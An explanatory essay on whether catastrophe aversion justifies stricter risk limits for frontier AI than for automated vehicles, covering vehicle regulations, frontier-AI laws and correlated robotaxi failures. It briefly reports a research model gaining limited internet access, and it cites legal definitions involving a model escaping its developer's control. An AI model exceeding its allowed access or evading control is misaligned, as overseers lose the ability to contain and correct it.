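# Catastrophe aversion as an argument for stricter limits on frontier AI than on automated vehicles

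## What does the argument claim?

A thousand car crashes that each kill one person cause as many deaths as a single explosion that kills a thousand. Risk researchers have long asked whether a society should regard the two as equally bad. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, uses much the same pair of cases. In 1984, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked more generally how much weight one accident that kills N people should get relative to N accidents that each kill one. The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for many small accidents over one large one when the average number of deaths is the same.

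An automated vehicle has a system that performs the whole driving task in the conditions for which it is approved. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available. A fatal crash involving an automated vehicle usually kills one or two people. A frontier model might never kill anyone, or it might help someone release a pathogen that kills millions. Some people conclude from this contrast that a consistent society would set stricter limits on frontier models than on automated vehicles. Others conclude that society is too strict with automated vehicles.

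Safety engineers seldom compare frontier AI with automated vehicles, partly because they assess them differently. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers judge a self-driving car in its context of use, meaning particular roads, speed limits and weather. People who assess frontier models look beyond any one application, for example at whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Comparing the two requires a common measure, and the argument uses deaths.

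### The premises

The case for tighter frontier limits has four premises.

1. Automated vehicles cause harms that are frequent, small and independent of one another, while frontier models could cause harms that are rare, correlated and vast.
2. Large simultaneous losses deserve more than proportional weight, so that one event with a thousand deaths counts for more than a thousand events with one death each.
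3. Some of the losses that frontier models could cause are irreversible.
4. One rule for tolerable risk should govern both technologies.

The conclusion is that limits on frontier models should be tighter than limits on automated vehicles.

The first premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is crash counts for roads and expert opinion for frontier models. According to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, 36,297 fatal crashes killed 39,254 people that year, or about 1.08 deaths per fatal crash. Humans were driving in almost all of these crashes, so the figures apply to automated vehicles only if those vehicles fail in roughly the way cars do now. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate harms up to 2030. On average, the experts gave a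 21.5% probability to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities if organisations and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to such things as democratic norms, so the figure is not the probability of a million deaths.

The standard illustration of the second premise comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote. Sunstein imagines three environmental problems: the first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths, so a government that only multiplied probabilities by deaths would be indifferent among them. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people (about two-thirds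 of the American population at the time) is more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

The third premise, on irreversibility, concerns whether survivors can correct the mistake, since every death is irreversible for the person who dies. After several of its cars drove into closed stretches of highway in 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software on its whole fleet and suspended highway driving. No such correction would be possible after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the failure odds that engineers accept for bridges, dams, aircraft and reactors with the odds of extinction that many people seem comfortable with. It argues that, with everyone's lives at stake and no second chance, the tolerated risk should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper.

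The first three premises imply nothing about vehicles without the fourth. Transport and AI regulators could set different standards and never have to reconcile them. One reason to want a common rule is economic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts the consistent allocation of safety resources among the benefits of a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability of a given amount of harm. Suppose the last million dollars spent on vehicle safety saves one life, and the same sum spent on frontier safety would save ten on average. Moving the money would then save nine more lives at no extra cost. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar proposal in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, where he urges governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. A single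 rule of this sort would still give different limits for different technologies, because their consequences differ.

The second and third premises are separate reasons for the conclusion. Someone who gives no extra weight to a thousand deaths happening at once may still think that a society should take special care to avoid losses it cannot recover from.

### The rival reading

A person can accept the demand for consistency but conclude that the strict treatment of automated vehicles is the anomaly and that regulators should loosen it.

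On the vehicle side, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that requiring flawless machines while accepting deaths caused by human drivers is a "double standard", and that it leads to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Slotkin's main evidence is that Waymo's vehicles, over more than 220 million miles, had 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers had on the same roads. These are the company's own figures, though Slotkin notes that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. An earlier New York Times op-ed by a neurosurgeon, which Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, makes a comparison with medical trials. Researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo, and the op-ed argues that there is likewise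 a "public health imperative" to put more automated vehicles on the road.

Some campaigners defend the strictness that Slotkin objects to. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the campaign group Families for Safe Streets demands that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers. The group considers human driving a poor benchmark because it is the harm that policy ought to eliminate; one would not judge a new seat belt by asking whether it works as well as no belt. Opponents can reply that if vehicles five times safer than human drivers took over all driving in the United States, the 2024 toll of 39,254 road deaths would fall to about 7,850, yet a tenfold rule would keep those vehicles off the road. This calculation does not show how far existing rules delay safety gains, and Zipper (2026), in Bloomberg CityLab, is openly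 sceptical that regulations which hinder automated vehicles are in effect killing people.

Others think vehicles should face the tougher standard. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* argues that driving software must be much more accurate and dependable than language models, because the lives of people inside and outside the vehicle depend on it. The language models in that comparison support desktop and phone apps. Anyone who makes this comparison has either rejected the first premise or not considered it.

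### Measuring the risk

Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added together. If a plant has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 500 people and otherwise harms nobody, its expected deaths are 0.01 × 500 = 5. Five is the average over many imagined repetitions, although each repetition ends in either 500 deaths or none.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 11.54 road deaths per 100,000 people, which makes the average American's individual risk from traffic about 1 in 8,700 a year. Societal risk is how often an activity causes accidents of each size, counted over everyone exposed. TU Delft's chapter illustrates the difference with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. With 1,000 such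 cars on the road, the country can expect 0.01 deaths a year, or one per century. With 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths a year. Each owner's risk is the same in both cases, but the public may well find the second intolerable.

Two hazards can also pose the same individual risk but different societal risks when they expose the same number of people. Suppose each person in a village of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a household accident. If the households were instead perfectly safe, but a chemical works next door had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of exploding and killing the whole village, individual risk would be the same, and so would expected deaths, at 0.01 a year. Only the societal risk would differ, because household accidents kill one person at a time and the explosion would kill 1,000 at once.

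The two villages differ in how correlated their harms are. Harms are independent when one happening doesn't change the probability of the others, and correlated when they tend to happen together. A worn tyre on one car does not make a tyre on another car more likely to burst, but an error in an AI model that thousands of firms rely on could hurt all of them in the same week. Insurers already worry about this. The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's mistake.

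Correlation does not change the expected number of deaths, and it is sometimes welcome. The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which one. If they take one plane each, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all die and a three-in-four chance that all live. Either way, each person's risk is one in four and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought the family should fly together, because nobody would then be left to mourn. The American President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

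### Three senses of "stricter"

Limits on frontier models can be tighter in at least three ways: they can allow a lower frequency of the harmful event, allow fewer expected deaths, or put a heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. An argument that establishes one of these may leave the others open.

The first two are easy to confuse. Expected deaths per year equal the frequency of an event times the deaths it causes, so an event that kills a thousand times as many people must be a thousand times rarer just to keep expected deaths equal. Suppose a country tolerates 100 single-death crashes a year from automated vehicles and is choosing a limit for frontier AI events that would each kill 1,000 people.

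| Tolerated events | Expected deaths a year | Frequency, compared with vehicle limit | Expected deaths, compared with vehicle limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vehicle crashes a year, 1 death each | 100 | – | – |
| 1 frontier event a year, 1,000 deaths | 1,000 | 100 times stricter | 10 times looser |
| 1 frontier event in 10 years, 1,000 deaths | 100 | 1,000 times stricter | equal |
| 1 frontier event in 100 years, 1,000 deaths | 10 | 10,000 times stricter | 10 times stricter |

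A regulator with no catastrophe aversion, who gives each death the same weight however many others occur with it, would still insist on the limit of one event in ten years. Stricter limits on frequency therefore follow from the size of the event alone, once one rule covers both technologies. The second premise is needed only to justify a still stricter limit, one event in a hundred years, which would accept fewer expected deaths from frontier models than from vehicles. Irreversibility might also support that limit.

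Taken literally, Russell's figures in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) describe a limit that is stricter on frequency but much looser on expected deaths. Russell reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which is 10 to 100 times stricter in frequency. But suppose a meltdown would kill 1,000 people. Its expected deaths at the tolerated rate are 0.0001 a year, while a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths a year, 80,000 times as many. Equal expected deaths would require a yearly chance of extinction of about one in 80 trillion. Russell was talking to a journalist and may have meant the figures as a ceiling.

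The comparison also depends on what the limit counts. In TU Delft's car example, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 per vehicle gives 100 expected deaths a year from 10 million vehicles. If each of 20 frontier models had the same yearly chance of causing an event that kills a million people, such an event would happen about once in 5,000 years. Expected deaths would still be 200 a year, twice the toll from the cars, even though both rules would set the same numerical limit.

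A law can also be made stricter by changing the burden of proof while leaving the numerical limit the same. Suppose the law tolerates a given disaster at most once in 10,000 years. Under a light burden, a developer may proceed until a regulator shows that the risk is higher than that, whereas under a heavy burden the developer must first show that it is lower. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends the heavy burden for a single joint project to build artificial general intelligence. It cites the US nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designers to show that their designs would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The AGI project would stop at any checkpoint where it could not make its case, even if only because nobody yet knew how. Such a demonstration usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that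 a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are already common for nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, and proposes them for frontier models.

The burden of proof matters more when the risk is hard to measure. An operator of automated vehicles can count crashes over hundreds of millions of miles, so the light and heavy burdens will often lead to the same decision. Koessler and colleagues describe risk estimates for frontier models as still highly unreliable. That is one reason developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards, as a proxy for risk. When no one can show whether a risk is above or below the limit, the developer can proceed under the light burden but not under the heavy one.

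## How strict are today's limits on automated vehicles and on frontier models?

Before a manufacturer can sell a fully automated vehicle in the European Union, an approval authority has to accept its evidence that the vehicle is safe. The EU, California and New York don't require similar approval before a developer releases a frontier model. The EU's vehicle rules also include an example figure for tolerable deaths, which the laws on frontier models do not.

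### The EU rule for vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design rather than each car. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the automated driving system is free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This baseline includes the deaths that human driving causes.

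The regulation sets exact requirements for some situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When a car travelling 60 km/h more slowly cuts in, most automated vehicles must avoid a crash only if they have more than 1.64 seconds before contact.

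Some crashes will therefore remain even if a vehicle meets every such requirement, and the manufacturer must set its own criteria for how many are acceptable. A footnote to this rule suggests that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" for bringing automated vehicles to market. The Commission based the figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The footnote also lets a manufacturer use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

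The figure involves no catastrophe aversion. It counts deaths rather than crashes, so a coach crash that kills 20 people has the same weight as 20 crashes that kill one person each.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published non-binding guidance on how to apply the regulation. That guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), describes the footnote as "merely one example" of how accident data might be used. A manufacturer could instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions, or the energy of impacts. The manufacturer also chooses which human-driven service to compare its vehicle with: a taxi for a robotaxi, a bus for a shuttle, or a truck for a vehicle that runs between hubs. Where good data are lacking, it may propose an estimate based on expert judgement.

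Ciuffo and colleagues also give manufacturers reasons to set a stricter target than the one in the footnote. An average over all EU traffic includes drunk and careless drivers, so it understates how well a competent driver performs, and a manufacturer could set a stricter target to correct for that. Manufacturers may also allow for the "particular low societal acceptance" of crashes involving automated vehicles. The guidance thus permits but does not require companies to respond to public attitudes by holding their vehicles to a tougher standard than human drivers.

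The EU also limits total harm, whatever the rate per hour, by capping the number of vehicles. Since 2022 it has allowed driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting that cap, starting with automated valet parking. In exchange, it requires self-parking cars to stay at or below 30 km/h and to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path. The amendment did not change the 10⁻⁷ footnote.

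After approval, the manufacturer must still tell the authorities without delay about any crash in which someone needs medical help, and report every year on how the system performs on the road. If it performs worse than it did in the evidence submitted for approval, the authorities have grounds to raise this with the manufacturer.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. There are two because countries belong to different treaties (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where a regulator approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China.

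Both require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, which includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. The manufacturer must support its claim with a safety case that draws on simulation, track tests and road driving, and must have an audited safety management system. The rules also forbid software that changes its own driving behaviour while the vehicle is in use, and require a way to shut a vehicle down remotely.

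Neither set of rules states how many crashes or deaths a competent and careful driver would cause. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes the absence of a "single, bright-line performance metric". A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would confirm that the careful driver is a general concept and that manufacturers should explain how they apply it. A manufacturer might use crash data on a selected group of drivers, or model how an attentive driver would react in a given situation. The proposal does not rank these methods, so two manufacturers could satisfy the same rule with different levels of risk.

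Regulation No. 185 was still a draft on 30 July 2026, when a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

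GTR No. 26 is limited in a different way, because even after the forum adopts it, each country must write its own rule from the agreed template. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that finds it cannot adopt the text need only notify the forum and give its reason. In January, the agency asked the American public whether the draft conflicted with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation. China is already preparing a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detailed provisions, according to the meeting record in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

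| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Safety benchmark | Figure for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Comparable manual driving | 10⁻⁷ an hour, as an example |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until late January 2027 | Competent and careful human driver | None |
| GTR No. 26 | Adopted, but needs national legislation | Competent and careful human driver | None |

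### What the crash record can show

The largest body of evidence on whether automated vehicles meet such benchmarks comes from Waymo, which operates in the United States and so needed neither EU nor UN approval. In September 2026 Waymo published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. Its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

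The counts for the worst crashes are small. The 94% reduction that Slotkin cites, from Waymo's data up to March, means 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had 50. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it combines deaths with serious injuries. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles of average driving. That is too few for a reliable comparison of deaths, which the EU's figure counts.

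The comparison is also with the local average driver. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police, and it excludes freeways. It would like to compare its cars with drivers who are always sober and attentive, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate cannot be calculated. Without that rate, the 82% figure does not by itself show that Waymo meets the UN standard of a competent and careful driver, although a margin that wide makes it plausible. Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles in the data drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

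### Frontier laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

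California's definition counts only harm from a "single incident". If a model helped kill 51 people in one attack, the definition would cover it, but it would not cover 51 separate attacks with one victim each. The state has therefore singled out large simultaneous losses, as someone with catastrophe aversion would want, but it has not said how rare such losses must be.

The law mainly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk and which capability thresholds it uses, and must follow it. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation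 carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer could set a very high tolerance for risk in its framework and still comply, as long as it published and followed the framework.

New York nearly enacted a stricter law. The RAISE Act, as its legislature approved it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That resembles the EU's test for vehicles, although there is no human driver to compare a model with when judging what is reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature's leaders. The amended act drops the ban and closely follows California's definition and duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office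 in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly, with no minimum number of deaths. The definition covers significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet the act's requirements. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

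The code goes further than the American laws, because signatories must decide in advance what would make each risk acceptable and must not proceed if a risk fails that test. They define tiers of risk, mainly by what the model can do. They may add probability estimates, but the code does not require them to state the limit as a probability, and each developer chooses its own limit. A signatory sends its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but does not have to wait for the office's approval before release.

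The laws in California and New York state how large a harm has to be to count, and the EU's code lists kinds of harm, but none of the three sets a probability limit. A developer cannot tell from them whether a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such a harm would be too high.

### What developers commit to

Company frameworks might fill that gap, since the laws rely on them. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common failings was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, or risk threshold. Few companies specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

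OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used capability thresholds to address risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon, OpenAI would need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The framework gave no probability below which the risk would be acceptable. xAI's framework of August 2025 included numerical targets, such as a model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries in tests, but nobody knows how many deaths that rate corresponds to.

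Companies have since loosened some commitments and tightened others. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It still publishes risk reports and has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November it said it had met that threshold.

OpenAI has tightened its internal procedures. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This brings its process closer to the one that vehicle manufacturers follow in Europe, but unlike those manufacturers, OpenAI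 both makes the case and decides whether to accept it. A safety case also has to argue that a system is safe enough by some standard, so the new procedure gives OpenAI a reason to state one.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that all the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

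This would be a capability threshold, and it is contested. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure of capability would not determine how much risk a lab may take at each level, because that would depend on what counted as adequate safeguards.

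Some employees of these companies have given their own estimates of the danger. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so the estimate is about systems that do not yet exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction or even deaths. These are personal judgements about the future of AI as a whole, not a company's formal risk assessment, and other experts would give much lower figures.

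They are nonetheless far above any proposed limit. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. Stuart Russell's suggested ceiling for extinction is between a million and ten million times lower. If Hubinger is even roughly right, a law that adopted Russell's ceiling would stop the development of more capable models until someone could show that the risk was far smaller. Present laws set no such limit, so Hubinger's estimate has no legal consequence.

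### Which regime is stricter?

The vehicle rules are somewhat stricter about the frequency of harm, because they at least offer a figure. The difference is smaller than the precise figure of 10⁻⁷ suggests, since a manufacturer in the EU can choose another metric and the UN rules have no figure. In both fields, companies do much of the work of defining an acceptable risk. Vehicle manufacturers, however, have to justify their choice against human driving, for which there are decades of crash records. Frontier developers have no such comparison, because there are no records of how often careful people doing the same work as an AI model cause a pandemic.

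The gap is wider for expected deaths. Under the EU rule, replacing human drivers with automated vehicles should not increase deaths for the same amount of travel. No frontier law contains a comparable ceiling. Hubinger's estimate of a 1% yearly chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Even if that estimate is 10,000 times too high, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, and no provision in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code states whether that is tolerable. The laws may still reduce the danger by making developers look for it and report it.

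The burden of proof is also heavier for vehicle manufacturers than for AI developers, at least in Europe. A manufacturer there must persuade an authority before the first sale, whereas a developer that signs the EU's code judges its own model by its own criteria and informs the AI Office. The contrast is weaker in the United States, where federal law lets manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle safety standards, though states can add requirements. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles before putting driverless cars into public service, and the department can suspend that permit. A developer can release a frontier model in California without a permit, provided it publishes the required documents and follows its own framework.

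## Are vehicle harms really independent, and frontier harms really correlated?

The EU's example figure for vehicles averages deaths over hours of driving, while California's frontier law counts only the harm done in a single incident. That difference makes sense if automated vehicles fail one at a time and a frontier model could harm a great many people at once, which is the argument's first premise. But hundreds of robotaxis have already stopped at once, and frontier models often harm one user at a time. The two technologies differ more clearly in how many people a single failure could kill.

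### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose a country has N automated vehicles, and each has a probability p of a failure that kills one person in a given year. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of deaths is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly total scatters around that average, is

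Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If vehicles fail independently, the variance is Np(1 − p). The bracketed term increases it because each vehicle can fail alongside N − 1 others, so even a tiny correlation adds up across a large fleet.

With 100,000 vehicles and a failure probability of 0.001, the country can expect 100 deaths a year. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 10, and nearly every year will have between 70 and 130 deaths. If the correlation r between any two vehicles' failures is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 100. An engineer who compared vehicles two at a time would hardly notice this correlation, because learning that one vehicle had failed would raise the chance that another had failed only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

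The standard deviation does not determine how bad the worst year could be, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same correlation. Software quality might vary, so that no vehicle fails in half of all years and each has a 0.2% chance of failing in the other half. Or vehicles might fail independently in almost every year, with a one-in-a-million yearly chance that all 100,000 fail from a common cause, meaning one fault that makes many units fail together. Both patterns have a correlation of about 0.001.

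| Pattern of failures | Expected deaths a year | Standard deviation | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | About 130 deaths |
| Good and bad years | 100 | About 100 | About 200 deaths, every second year |
| Rare failure of the whole fleet | 100 | About 100 | 100,000 deaths, once in a million years |

Only the last pattern includes the kind of catastrophe the argument is about. Evidence that failures are correlated is therefore not enough to support the first premise, which also depends on how many people the largest common failure could kill.

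### Robotaxis that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stalled in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), so roughly one in ten failed.

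The police reported no injuries, although online videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stalled cars. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours and who did not dare get out into the traffic. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's servers and that the driving software was a less likely cause. By late July neither Baidu nor the government had published an explanation.

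In April, China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not failed. Cities resumed issuing permits after a national safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By 3 August, Apollo Go was taking passengers in three districts of Wuhan, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Such a long pause after an event with no reported injuries suggests that the authorities worried about what a larger joint failure might do.

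A power cut had caused a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left nearly a third of the city without electricity. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from company staff that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

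SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the fullest account of the consequences. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to retrieve it. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. The filing mentions no deaths or injuries.

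Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. The cars depended on the same group of remote staff, who could not help all of them at once. This kind of correlation can grow with the fleet. If ten cars need help, staff may respond to each in seconds, but if 800 do, most must wait. SFMTA therefore wants emergency planning requirements to increase with the number of vehicles.

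Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. The variance formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each failure kills the same number of people whether or not others occur at the same time. An ambulance can drive around one stalled car but perhaps not around a street full of them, so correlation can raise expected deaths even though it doesn't change the expected number of failures.

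Cars running identical software can also repeat a mistake at different times. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Neither car had passengers and the damage was minor. Any other Waymo car running that software might have made the same error, but few would have encountered a pickup towed that way.

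Shared software also made the repair easier. Waymo began sending out a correction on 20 December and had updated its whole fleet by 12 January. Nobody could correct a bad habit in every human driver that quickly. But the same system could also send a faulty update to every car.

### What a hacked fleet could do

An attacker could stop many cars at once without waiting for a rare situation on the road. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated such an attack in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*. A two-lane road becomes impassable when a stalled car in one lane is within about 14 metres of a stalled car in the other, because no car can fit between them. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of stalled cars, so the chance of a blockage rises steeply as more cars stall. For a two-lane road one kilometre long, the paper's formula gives a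 22% chance of a complete blockage with three stalled cars per lane, 64% with six and 98% with twelve.

When Vivek and colleagues applied this to the street map of Manhattan, the network broke into disconnected pieces at about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, leaving few people able to reach a hospital by road and few fire engines able to reach a fire. A rush-hour attack on a single large carmaker, with about a tenth of the city's vehicles, would have more than a 40% chance of breaking up the network this way. The grid as a whole stayed connected when fewer than about 2,500 cars stalled. San Francisco is a different city, but its 829 Waymos were well under that number, which may help explain why the power cut caused long delays but not paralysis.

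An attacker might also try to make the cars crash. *Kill Switch* (2019), by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, estimates how many people such an attack on ordinary internet-connected cars would kill. It assumes that malware would infect 80% of the vulnerable cars, that 7% of cars would be on the road at rush hour, that 80% of the infected cars on the road would crash, and that one crash in 200 would kill someone. These assumptions give one death for every 4,500 vulnerable cars. The group then raised the rate to one in 1,000, because an attacker could switch off airbags and steer cars towards people, and because emergency services might be overwhelmed. It applied the higher rate to three million cars, about what a leading carmaker sells in the United States in a year, to get its headline figure of 3,000 deaths.

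The increase from one in 4,500 to one in 1,000 is guesswork, but extending the two rates to larger attacks gives a rough estimate of the worst case.

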